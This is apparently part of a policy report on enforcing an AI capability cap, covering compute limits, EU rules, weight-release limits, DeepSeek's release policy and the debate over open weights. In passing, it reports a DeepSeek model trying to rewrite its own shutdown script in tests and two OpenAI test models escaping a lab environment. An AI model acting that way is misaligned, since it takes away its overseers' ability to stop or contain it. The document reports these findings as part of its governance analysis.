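The European Union already has a compute test for modified models, but uses it only to decide who is responsible for a model. The EU's AI Act gives legal duties to the "provider" of a general-purpose model, usually the company that developed it. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission (2025) says that someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification significantly changes the model's capabilities, generality or "systemic risk", the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models. As a rough guide, a modification meets this condition if it used more than a third as much compute as training the original model.

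If a modifier cannot know or estimate the original model's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

For the 100-billion-weight model from the first section, a third of the original compute is 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, twenty times MIRI's limit on post-training. None of the improvements to that model in the earlier table would reach the one-third threshold, including the two that MIRI would ban. The European Commission accepts that few modifications meet the test today and describes the test as forward-looking. The high threshold is partly deliberate, since the Commission's *General FAQ* presents it as a way to let most developers build on existing models without new duties. The guidelines aren't legally binding, and officials still have to judge each case.

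The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model, and it wanted to treat large and small models equally. MIRI's limit is a fixed number, so the gap between the two limits widens as models grow. Someone modifying a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP could use more than 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP before the European test applied. That is over three thousand times as much as MIRI would allow.

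A third of the original compute may be a sensible threshold for making whoever modifies a model take on the provider's duties. But it is far too high for detecting whether the model has become more capable, since Muennighoff and colleagues got their result with less than a hundred-thousandth of the original compute. One of the Commission's reasons for the threshold could still be useful for a cap. It argues that the original provider can't reasonably foresee how a modification this large would change the systemic risk. This seems to imply that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller ones, so a government could require developers to estimate how much a model's capabilities would improve after release before they publish it.

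The Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2026, but CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports that the Commission's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies and expects these to intensify.

### Could governments tighten the limits?

The most direct response is to lower the thresholds. Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the United States and China must both agree to keep the change beyond 30 days. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a panel of experts that would revise the limit whenever a new model matched an older one's test results with less compute.

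Finke (2026) notes in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that better data and algorithms keep improving the models people can train within a fixed compute limit, so regulators would have to keep lowering the thresholds to hold the same level of ability out of reach. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP after five years, an amount of computation that 16 H100s can do in three days. Barnett cites estimates of up to sixtyfold a year, and at that rate the ban would have to fall almost to today's monitoring threshold in the first year.

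A single advance can also use up much of a year's allowance. When Moonshot published Kimi K3, it also released a technical report and some of its software. *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (The Decoder, 2026) reports the company's claim that the new architecture gets 2.5 times as much intelligence from each unit of compute. If the claim holds for other developers who copy the design, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP can now produce a model that used to take 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

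Low thresholds also affect far more people. One H100 can do 10¹⁹ FLOP in about three hours, so a limit low enough to catch the fine-tuning on 1,000 examples would apply to anyone who rented a single chip for an afternoon. Hospitals, universities and small companies would need permission to adapt open-weight models. The limit would still not affect scaffolds.

Governments could instead lower the size limit for unmonitored clusters. Scher and colleagues suggest that it might have to fall to eight H100s. Halving the limit in this way would slow people down but not stop them, because eight chips could still reach 10²³ FLOP in 21 weeks, and their 0.64 TB of memory would be just enough to hold Kimi K2.6.

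It would also give inspectors many more small sites to find, and they would already struggle to find much larger ones. Koopmanschap and Barten examined how data centres become harder to spot as they shrink. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a building of its size, so satellites can usually spot it. With 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's. With 100, the whole site fits in a 12-metre container. At the speed used above, the largest site would reach the post-training limit in about three hours, the middle one in about 28 hours and the smallest in about 12 days.

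Inspectors would have to rely on sales records, informants and intelligence agencies for the smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave perhaps a million unaccounted for. That is close to the typical covert Chinese stock in Plan A's model, which is 1.5 million H100-equivalents before any searches. A project with that many chips could do 10²³ FLOP in about a minute, so a limit on post-training would restrain it only if inspectors found the chips.

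Limits on research would address the cause of falling compute requirements. MIRI's draft restricts work on better training methods for general-purpose AI, more efficient AI chips and ways of training across scattered sites, but not applied work such as drug discovery. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, few enough to keep track of. But they also estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have at least basic technical knowledge of AI, and a good engineer could use many of the techniques described in the earlier sections.

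Restricting research would have serious drawbacks. The draft calls such restrictions controversial and "normally a bad idea", and accepts them only on the view that a halt would fail otherwise. Methods that researchers have already published would remain available. The draft is also unclear about scaffolds. It excludes prompting from the methods used to create frontier models, but its commentary counts better algorithms for inference as restricted research. Since a scaffold is ordinary software, a ban on improving scaffolds would be hard to separate from a ban on much ordinary programming.

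Research limits would also conflict with Plan A's rule that companies publish their methods. And as Barnett notes, rules aimed at human researchers would be far less effective once AI could automate their work.

A wider margin between the cap and any published model avoids most of these enforcement problems, because it doesn't depend on catching people who modify the model. Compute limits would still help by reducing the margin needed. As an invented example, suppose further training could give outsiders a compute-equivalent gain of 4 with unlimited compute, but only 1.5 below 10²² FLOP. Suppose also that a scaffold gives them another factor of 5. If the effects multiply, the margin would have to be a factor of 20 without compute limits and 7.5 with them.

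The margin disadvantages everyone who wants to use open-weight models. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a margin of 7.5 equals nearly two years of better methods, and a margin of 20 equals nearly three. Businesses and researchers would have to do without the extra ability or pay for access to a closed model. Governments would also need the power to stop a developer publishing a model inside the margin. A limit on training compute doesn't give them that power, because the developer may have trained the model within the limit.

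## Could limits on releasing weights be enforced, and which exist?

A government can usually stop a company from publishing a model's weights, but it can do almost nothing about the weights once they are public. A release limit could therefore work if it covered every developer able to train a model near the capability cap, and did so before any of them published one. As of December 2026, the rules fall well short of that. Most address misuse, and the one that deals most explicitly with publishing frontier-level weights is a policy DeepSeek wrote for itself.

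### What publication changes

Before publication, the weights sit on machines that one company controls. An official can find the company, order it to wait and threaten its managers with fines or prosecution. After publication, the official would have to find everyone who downloaded the files. Kimi K3's weights are 1.56 TB, which someone with a one-gigabit connection can download in about three and a half hours. If only 100 people did this before the page came down, and the police had a 99% chance of finding each copy, they would have a 37% chance of finding all of them. With 1,000 copies, the chance would be less than one in 20,000.

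Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image generator. After its release, people discovered that it could produce sexual images of children. The model was eventually removed from its official page, but copies still circulate.

A government can restrict access to a model while the company still holds the weights. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all its customers worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. If Anthropic had already published the weights, the order would not have affected the copies people had. Khawam argues that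 export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only "at the right chokepoints". Unpublished weights are one chokepoint, and advanced chips and the companies that rent them out are probably others.

The government lifted the order nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to additional safeguards. In *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, Cody (2026) says the reversal showed how hard it was to sustain the restriction while comparable abilities were available elsewhere. So even a control that works technically may not survive politically if it covers only one company.

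### Kinds of release rule

Governments could limit release in several ways, and they would probably combine them.

| Rule | Who must obey | What would reveal a breach | What authorities can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing above a set ability | Developers | The download page, then tests of the published model | Fine or prosecute the developer, or cut off its chips |
| Testing before release | Developers and testers | A model without approval, or a higher score in a later test | Punish concealment and make the next test stricter |
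| Delayed release | Developers | The publication date | Fine the developer |
| Access for vetted users | Developers and every approved user | A copy outside the group | Close accounts on the developer's servers, or prosecute whoever leaked the weights |
| Controls on hosting or export | Cloud companies, download sites and exporters | Public listings, customer records and sales records | Remove listings and cut off large users |

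None of the measures in the last column removes the copies that people have already made.

Violations of a release rule are easier to detect than violations of a compute limit, because anyone can see openly published weights, while a hidden cluster can train a model for months before inspectors find it. The United States and China could each monitor what the other's companies release without sending inspectors. However, inspectors can shut down an illegal cluster once they find it, while a government that finds illegal weights online can only punish the publisher.

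A ban on releasing the weights of models above a set capability level fits a capability cap most directly. Regulators would set that level some distance below the cap, and developers could publish any model under the release limit. Officials can't tell how capable a model is from its download page, so in practice models would need to be tested before release.

Those tests would have to be much more cautious than tests of a closed model, which a company can withdraw if the testers were wrong. As an invented example, suppose testers estimate how capable outsiders could eventually make each model, and regulators allow publication if the estimate is at least 10 points below the cap. If the errors in these estimates have a standard deviation of 5 points, a model estimated at exactly 10 points below the cap has about a 2% chance of eventually exceeding it. If developers publish 30 such models during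 the stop, and the errors are independent, the chance that at least one exceeds the cap is about 50%. Requiring a 15-point margin reduces that chance to about 4%. Assuming that every model is right at the limit isn't especially pessimistic, because developers would have good commercial reasons to publish there.

Delaying the release of a model's weights gives people time to prepare defences. While the leading models are still improving, it also widens the gap between them and the released model. They gained about 16 points on Epoch AI's index in the seven months to November 2026, so at that speed a six-month delay would leave a newly released model roughly 14 points behind. Under a fixed ceiling, a delay would not widen the gap, because a model finished five points below the ceiling would still be five points below it when the delay ended.

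Developers can give vetted users access to a model through their own servers or by sending them the weights. With server access, nobody outside the developer has the weights, and the developer can close an account. If users receive the weights, the limit holds only if none of them leaks the weights. In February 2023 Meta gave its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights online. If 50 organisations held a near-ceiling model and each had a 1% chance of leaking it in any year, the chance of at least one leak over five years would be 92%. A developer can hide a different mark in each copy to identify whoever leaked it, which should make approved users more careful but doesn't undo a leak.

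Controls on hosting are the only rules in the table that still have much effect after publication, because they restrict use. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) recommends dropping export controls that fail to achieve their aims, and points instead to the firms that provide access to models. The most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity, as Webster (2026) notes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, so most people will use a copy that a company hosts. But a state with hidden chips, the kind of user most likely to break a cap, won't need a host.

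Export controls on open weights would also require developers to check the identity of every downloader. Just Security argues that this would destroy the core of open access while doing little about domestic misuse. The US government avoided this problem in its export rule of January 2025. *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains that the rule covered advanced chips and certain closed weights but excluded any model whose weights were public. A company that needed a licence to send its weights to a foreign customer could therefore publish them without one. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

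### DeepSeek's policy

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of how it will decide whether to release a model's weights. The company says it will keep publishing weights, but it now decides separately whether to host a model and whether to publish its weights. It rates each model at one of three levels in each of four areas of risk: cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of control. The table combines the accounts in 程's *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (2026) and *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

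| Level | The model compared with others in that area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety procedures |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Analysis against red lines, strict safeguards, testing without guardrails, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | Analysis showing a documented safety margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

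DeepSeek's red lines are the levels of risk it treats as unacceptable. For L2 models, the company must also consider releasing in stages, and it is supposed to prefer safeguards that still work after release.

DeepSeek's policy is more useful to a cap than most safety policies for two reasons. It judges each area separately, so a model with a mediocre overall ranking can still face the strictest conditions. According to 赵 (2026), in *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*, its definition of loss of control also includes a model improving itself or independently building and improving other AI systems. A covert project would want this ability more than any other from a near-ceiling model.

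Before publishing a model, DeepSeek will also test it without the filters that run on its own servers, since those filters don't come with the download. In an evaluation commissioned by DeepSeek, the safety organisation Concordia AI found in November that one of the company's models tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the company's guardrails, and in 12% with them.

Even so, testing the model without guardrails on the day of release does not measure any capability it gains afterward, so DeepSeek would have to estimate that gain and include it in the safety margin.

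Outsiders would also find it hard to know whether DeepSeek had broken its own policy. The company relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits, and doesn't commit to publishing its full margin analyses. Its ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from management and teams such as safety, law and product, and invites outside experts only when it thinks they are needed. DeepSeek does require the people who evaluate a model to be independent of those who manage its release. 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, doubts that companies will strictly follow their own rules when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

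After release, DeepSeek plans to monitor public reports about its models and accept complaints. It also relies on licence terms that cover the harms in its policy. These terms offer weak protection because DeepSeek publishes its weights mainly under the MIT licence, which hardly restricts use, and stricter licences are hard to enforce. CFG cites allegations that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, although Meta's licence prohibited this.

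### Testing and licensing in the United States

In July 2026, Anthropic called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. Testers would check for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release, and less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt. Anthropic opposes banning open weights as a category, and thinks testing should determine whether a particular open model poses a greater risk than a closed one. Alongside testing, Anthropic wants tighter controls on selling chips to China and action against large-scale distillation.

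Anthropic made this statement after reports that US officials might ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. It argued that such a ban would do nothing about misuse, because bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. The same reasoning applies to a capability cap. A US ban on using the models would protect Anthropic from competition, which the company says has never been its aim, but covert projects anywhere in the world could still get the weights.

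Some officials had also suggested export controls on Chinese open models in retaliation for alleged distillation. An essay on Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models a terrible idea but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels. Anthropic holds a similar position.

The US government has begun to vet models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, describes the system as de facto licensing under a framework that the administration had not released by mid-October. It was unclear which models the framework covered, who could see it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Open-weight developers can't plan around unpublished rules, and China could hardly agree to match them.

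Requiring a licence to publish weights might also conflict with the First Amendment of the US Constitution. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, says it is unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system regardless. If courts did treat weights as speech, a licensing requirement would be especially vulnerable, because American courts rarely let officials block speech in advance, and a release limit is of little use unless it applies before publication.

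Amodei's later proposals for federal law would help with detection. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists proposals that include risk assessments, testing, audits, and the outside evaluators from Amodei's September essay. An evaluator working inside a company would probably hear of a planned release while officials could still stop it.

### Europe and China

The EU's AI Act exempts developers who publish a model under a free and open-source licence from some documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. The Act's voluntary Code of Practice advises developers of both open and closed models to take core safety measures before release. CFG notes that, because open models are difficult to monitor after release, the Code emphasises safeguards before release and clear information for later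 users.

The Act also lets the European Commission require a provider to withdraw or recall a model. This could take a closed model off the European market, but the provider of an open model could do little more than delete its own download page.

China's government could stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, by law or by other means, so Webster infers that it did not consider the release of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. In July 2026 Xi Jinping called for encouraging "open source and openness", which some observers took as a firm commitment to open weights. Webster disagrees, because in the same speech Xi called for security and controllability, and for better measures against loss of control. On Webster's reading, Beijing wants both openness and control and hasn't decided how to balance them.

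Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead Beijing to restrict open releases, because the state already monitors the platforms dissidents would need to reach people. He thinks a cyber threat to Chinese interests is a more likely reason. But open releases have won Chinese companies attention, investment and users abroad, and they let companies with few chips spread their models without serving every user themselves. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) also finds that state support has played a substantial role in China's open-weight development but is not guaranteed to continue.

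### Rules against misuse and rules for a cap

A rule against misuse is based on how much harm a release would add to what people can already do. If an equally dangerous model is already public, another one may add little, so it makes sense for DeepSeek to compare each candidate with the strongest open model. But this comparison allows the standard to rise whenever a stronger model is released. Suppose a cap is set at 200 on some index, regulators want published models to stay below 180, and the best open model scores 175. If one developer publishes a model at 190, every model below 190 could then count as L1 in DeepSeek's system, provided that risk in each area rises with the index score, whereas a rule designed to enforce the cap would keep the limit at 180.

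Keeping the limit where it is would still have some value after the first breach, because a second model near the ceiling would give outsiders another starting point for training and another teacher model with different strengths. But the benefit would be smaller than that of preventing the first release, and the pressure to give up the limit would be strong.

The two kinds of rule also need different tests. To prevent misuse, testers look for dangerous abilities in particular fields. To enforce a cap, they would have to measure general ability and skill at AI research, then add the largest gain anyone is likely to achieve during the stop. A model could pass every biology and cyberattack test and still be too close to the cap.

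Legal liability works only for misuse. Amodei wants AI companies to remain responsible for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz agrees that liability is vital, but says it isn't enough alone because the incentives are misaligned. Liability would do even less to enforce a cap, since a system above the cap might harm nobody for years, leaving no victim who could sue, so regulators would have to punish the forbidden release itself.

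### A state that declines to join

A release limit is only as strict as the rules in the most permissive country whose developers can reach the ceiling. CFG pointed out in 2025 that one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous to release, and the same is true of countries. Anthropic accepts that testing would have to be global, including China, to be effective. It thinks limited cooperation may be possible because preventing biological weapons is in China's interest too. That gives China a reason to cooperate against misuse, but it might not see the same interest in holding back a model merely because it is very capable.

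A limit adopted by the United States alone would probably achieve little. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development likely couldn't slow China and would redirect the global spread of open AI towards Chinese models. This is a good argument against a purely American limit, but not against one adopted by both the United States and China.

Compute controls could prevent releases from many of the remaining countries. A state without enough chips can't train a near-ceiling model from scratch, so if the United States and China controlled the supply of new chips, as Plan A proposes, few others could publish one. Distillation could get around this, so the agreement would also have to restrict distillation on a large scale, or at least require members to refuse service to countries that allow such releases.

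### Theft and leaks

Limits on release wouldn't stop someone who stole the weights from publishing them. DeepSeek's policy includes protecting its systems against theft and unauthorised publication, and any developer holding the weights of a model near the cap would need much stronger protection than an ordinary software company. A state that stole the weights would probably keep them to itself, which would avoid a public release but give the model to the kind of covert project that most threatens a cap.

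The very slow connections proposed in Plan A would help prevent theft of the weights, but they conflict with serving the public. For a file the size of Kimi K3's weights to take 20 years to copy, engineers would have to limit all outgoing traffic to about 2.5 kilobytes a second. A model writing 50 tokens a second sends roughly 200 bytes a second, so that limit would allow for the text of about 12 copies. A million copies serving customers would send 200 megabytes a second, enough to carry the weights out in a little over two hours if a thief could disguise them as ordinary answers. Slow connections therefore suit AIs doing research inside a guarded building much better than a commercial service.

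Companies may also guard their weights less carefully once similar ones are public. A developer safety framework from August 2025, available on METR's website, includes encrypting unreleased weights and limiting staff access to them, but exempts models inferior to an open-weight model already available. The exemption is reasonable when the concern is misuse, because a thief would gain little. Under a cap, regulators would want the safeguards to still apply to a model that is weaker overall but better at AI research.

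A developer that wanted to avoid a release limit could let its weights leak and blame a thief. Regulators could discourage this by penalising serious security failures whether or not anyone can prove intent. The penalty would have to outweigh what the company gained from the leak. If a leak happened anyway, the penalty would come too late to stop that model from undermining the cap.

### Models that are already public

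A limit on releasing weights would come too late for a ceiling near today's frontier, because Kimi K3.1 Pro and Ergo would already be close to it. If governments set the ceiling at the level of top human experts, today's open models are probably well below it, and a limit could take effect before anyone releases a model close to the ceiling.

That opportunity would end with the first near-ceiling release, so governments would need to agree on the limit while the ceiling was still rising. They would also have to apply it to new versions of existing models. Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro from weights that had been public for about three months, so a rule that covered only models trained from scratch would not have applied to it.

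## Would restricting release do more harm than good?

Banning all open-weight models would probably do more harm than good, but the case for restricting only those near the cap is much stronger. Several of the usual arguments for open weights get weaker as models approach the cap, because they depend on people being able to get a similar model elsewhere or on defenders being able to repair the damage. The argument that restrictions concentrate power gets stronger, and no proposal so far fully addresses it.

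### The industry's case

The best-known defence of open weights is NVIDIA's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter of 24 July that 235 companies eventually signed. Its first 25 signatories included Microsoft, Meta, Mistral and Hugging Face. They argue that startups, universities and public bodies can build on open models without training their own or paying frontier prices for every task, and that the resulting competition among developers, chipmakers and cloud companies lowers costs. They add that customers who run a model on their own machines keep control of their data and don't depend on one supplier. The signatories also argue that a few closed models would be single points of failure, which could go wrong in ways outsiders can't detect. They concede that developers can't control weights after release, but think prohibition is the wrong response.

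Masnick (2026) recounts that OpenAI and Google signed within days, after coverage had focused on their absence. Most of the signatories have something to gain. The Taiwanese security blogger knightmare (2026), in *開放權重之爭*, points out that chip and cloud companies profit when more people download and run models, while closed laboratories charge for access and market their monitoring as an advantage. Artzi (2026), in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, complains that self-interest on all sides has kept the debate shallow. That complaint is fair, but self-interest doesn't make the arguments wrong.

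One of the signatories' own points supports a narrow limit on release. They want organisations to save frontier models for "genuine frontier problems" and run cheaper, specialised models everywhere else. If most work doesn't need the best model, most users would lose little from a rule that withheld only the weights of models near the ceiling. It would mainly hurt people with frontier problems and those who need to run the best model privately.

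AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* objects to this sort of arrangement. It describes OpenAI and Meta converging on an unspoken rule that open models stay behind the frontier, a persistent gap publicly justified by uncertainty about the risks. A fixed cap would make that gap law for as long as the stop lasted.

### Poorer countries and a proposed bargain

*The Open-Weight Paradox*, by the Brazilian government adviser Vinicius Santana Gomes, argues on behalf of countries that can't train their own models. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. The rest can still download a smaller model and adapt it to their own languages and laws. If richer countries close this route, Gomes expects people to turn to informal copies, foreign cloud services and suppliers outside Western rules, where regulators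 see less. Gomes compares weights to strong encryption. The United States tried to restrict its export in the 1990s but failed because people could copy the code.

People can only turn elsewhere if a substitute exists. Someone who can't get one mid-range open model will easily find another, but near-ceiling models would have no substitutes if the same limit bound every developer able to train one. The comparison with encryption also fits published weights better than unpublished ones, because a competent programmer could write an encryption program from a public description, whereas few organisations can afford to train a near-ceiling model. Gomes accepts that access limits can reduce real risks from extreme capabilities. However, Gomes's objection would apply in full if a leading state stayed outside the agreement.

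The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a bargain that might lead the United States to publish more models. American laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, they would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. American open releases are currently voluntary and irregular, so developers can't plan around them, and many build on Chinese models instead.

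This could work well while the frontier is moving, because a year-old model is then far behind. Under a fixed cap, a year-old model may already be at the cap, and a promise to keep releasing models would soon require a company to publish weights near it. The independent evaluation would prevent this only if the evaluators allowed for capabilities that outsiders could add after release. Congress would also have to let a company skip a scheduled release without losing its protection. Otherwise, the company would have a strong reason to overstate how far its model was below the cap.

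### Do defenders need the weights?

The signatories argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' to find and fix weaknesses first. The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 is a good example. Closed models caused the attack, which came after two of OpenAI's test models escaped a laboratory environment, according to Fast Company Middle East. According to knightmare, the guardrails on commercial models reportedly couldn't distinguish Hugging Face's investigation from an attack and blocked its requests, so the company used an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai.

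The programmer antirez, who created the Redis database, argues that volunteers who maintain open-source software miss bugs they could otherwise find when they are left out of special access programmes. Attackers, he says, can meanwhile obtain frontier models or train open-weight ones for hacking.

Replying for Anthropic, Amodei accepts much of the letter, including its points about competition and customer control. But he doubts that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon using widely available materials. Defence would take years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried Covid-19 vaccines into use. He wants testing before release to settle such questions.

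The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* answers that the obstacles to making biological or chemical weapons are getting practical expertise, laboratory access, materials and equipment, and getting past the companies that screen orders, rather than finding text. This is a reasonable point about current models, but it is weaker for a model as good as the top human experts, which could supply much of the missing expertise, though not the materials.

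The evidence on hacking is still coming in. In early October, Lambert wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic's Claude Mythos had leaked in April. The open-weight GLM-5.3 had reached the same level, and little seemed to have changed a month after its release. Then came "Black October", a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures in widely used software. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the claim but is nervous about it, and no longer thinks "fine" is the right word. By then, Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. Lambert notes that an attacker would still have to get people to visit such a site, and sees open models as providing some balance between attackers and defenders.

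Whoever is right about hacking, the argument that open weights help defenders has little bearing on a capability cap. Defenders can patch a hole they find in Firefox, but if a covert project uses published weights to build a system above the ceiling, they have nothing to patch and probably no sign that anything has happened. They would still want near-ceiling models for ordinary security work, but they could use them on the developer's servers, with looser guardrails for people whose work the developer has checked. The Hugging Face case suggests that developers should arrange this access before an emergency, and these programmes would need to include the volunteers antirez describes.

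### What would outside safety researchers lose?

Anyone with the weights can study a model's internal workings, repeat the developer's tests and look for hidden behaviour without asking the company. This matters a great deal during a stop meant for alignment research. But the weights don't show how the company made the model and, as knightmare observes, people who download them may still not know the training data, the training code or the full test results.

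Those are the things evaluators most often lack. In an essay on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes producing a report for METR on the risk of losing control of AI. METR had to justify every piece of information it wanted to publish, and its staff couldn't simply ask a company to describe its training process. Companies could redact their answers, and for months only a small group within METR could discuss the evidence. A friend of Cotra's compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors, without seeing the blueprints.

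Under Plan A's rule of open research, outsiders could run fine-tuning experiments, but nobody, including a company's own researchers, could see the weights directly. Cotra argues that open research would make rules far easier to write and enforce, because competitors and independent scientists could check whether a company was complying. It would also make it harder to train secret loyalties into a model that a government or army depends on. For these purposes, open research is more useful than open weights.

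Some research on models' internal processing would still be harder. As a rough example, suppose a model has 100 layers and each produces 10,000 numbers for every token, stored in two bytes each. The full record of one token's processing is then 2 megabytes, which would take about 13 minutes to copy out at 2.5 kilobytes a second, the connection speed in the last section's example. Researchers would have to run their whole analysis inside the guarded data centre and take out only the results. They could develop their methods on weaker open models first, but some kinds of misbehaviour may appear only in the strongest models.

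In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander treats open algorithms as more dangerous than open weights, the reverse of Plan A's ranking. He objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open because he assumed that leaked algorithms would let anyone become a frontier laboratory. He finds that scarier than a world where people can use open weights "but not improve upon" them. However, the gains from further training and scaffolds described earlier show that people can improve open weights, at least to some extent. Under Plan A, opening the algorithms is an acceptable risk because the plan also controls the chips.

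Cotra says total transparency would be very hard to achieve, because companies would have to give up hugely valuable secrets and the United States would lose much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited arrangement that relies on outside auditors. If governments closed the weights of models near the capability cap without opening up the research, the objection that restricting release hinders safety research would be at its strongest, because outsiders would know least about the most important models.

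### Who would control near-ceiling AI?

A model just below Plan A's ceiling could do nearly all white-collar work. If only a few companies held such models, they could set prices, read their customers' data and decide what people may use AI for, subject to the governments that license them. Alexander describes the choice as one between living as "free yeomen" and living as "corporate serfs", because users can truly own an AI only if its weights are open. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, raises a similar concern in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He says people have a natural instinct that humanity should share something so important, and that a small group in one country should not decide who becomes a second-class citizen. He also criticises AI thinkers in the San Francisco area for moving from plans that need a large coalition to plans that rely on a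 small one.

People who rely on a hosted model risk losing access to it suddenly. When Anthropic switched off two models worldwide in June 2026 because of an American export order, its customers abroad had no say. Anyone running downloaded weights could have kept using them. This objection to restricting release applies to models at any capability level and becomes more serious as people depend on AI for more of their work.

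But weights give people much less power without chips to run them. If everyone could download the same near-ceiling model, the United States and China together could still run more than four times as many copies as the rest of the world combined, judging by Bogaart and colleagues' figures for shares of world compute. Publishing the weights would do more to protect other countries from censorship and high prices than from being outnumbered by American and Chinese copies.

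Publishing weights could also concentrate power further. If one government secretly used open weights to exceed the cap, it would have a more capable system than any company or state that obeyed. Cotra notes that when capabilities rise steeply, a small lead can quickly become an overwhelming advantage. People who fear concentrated power therefore have a reason to want the cap to hold and many countries to have a say in running it.

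Governments could spread access without publishing the weights by requiring companies to serve all lawful customers on equal terms, or by requiring each developer to license its model to several inspected hosts. The Manhattan Institute observes that competition among hosts pushes the price of open models towards the cost of computing, and competition among licensed hosts would have much the same effect. Every host is another place from which the weights could leak, but with five hosts the chance of a leak over five years would be 22%, compared with 92% for the 50 organisations in the earlier example. Customers would still need the permission of a host and its government, so these measures would do more to lower prices than to reduce dependence. Alexander thinks there are ways to stay free without open weights, but that they are fewer and harder.

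### Would compulsory publication slow the frontier?

Jake Gold, an AI infrastructure engineer, proposes nearly the opposite of a release limit. *An open letter to Dario* (Gold, 2026), written in September 2026, hours after Amodei called for slower progress, asks Amodei to support a law requiring companies to publish a model's weights on the day they release it to the public. Companies could keep internal and research models private. Gold argues that evaluators, compute thresholds and industry agreements all end in regulatory capture, because nobody outside the leading laboratories understands the details well enough to write the rules. He says big companies can afford to comply, while smaller rivals fall further behind.

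Gold doesn't explain the economics in detail, but the law would presumably slow the frontier by removing much of the profit from leading it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company spends $6 billion training a model and $3 billion running it, and sells $10 billion of access, for a profit of $1 billion. If it had to publish the weights at once, other hosts could offer the same model without having paid to train it. Competition might cut the company's sales to $3.5 billion at the same running cost, leaving only $0.5 billion to cover the $6 billion training run, and investors would be unlikely to fund another.

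Truth on the Market disputes a similar claim about open weights in general, that they would eliminate the investment needed to reach the frontier. It argues that free substitutes pose little threat to the developers of the best models if customers keep paying for those models. This is convincing when the free models are weaker, but less so as an answer to Gold, whose law would make the best model on sale free to download.

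The exemption for internal models is a bigger problem. A company could keep its best model to itself, use it for research and sell only the results, or offer the public something much weaker. Governments might also pay for secret development. The phrase "offered to the public" is also open to dispute, although Gold says there is nothing in the law to game or dodge. A company might sell to a few hundred selected businesses, for instance, and deny that this is an offer to the public.

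Gold's law might therefore slow commercial AI, which would help a policy of pacing, but it fits badly with a fixed cap. Once companies reach the ceiling, the cap itself stops further progress, so the law has little left to slow. Under the law, each company would then have to either publish a near-ceiling model, which would threaten the cap, or keep it from the public, which would produce the concentration that supporters of open weights fear.

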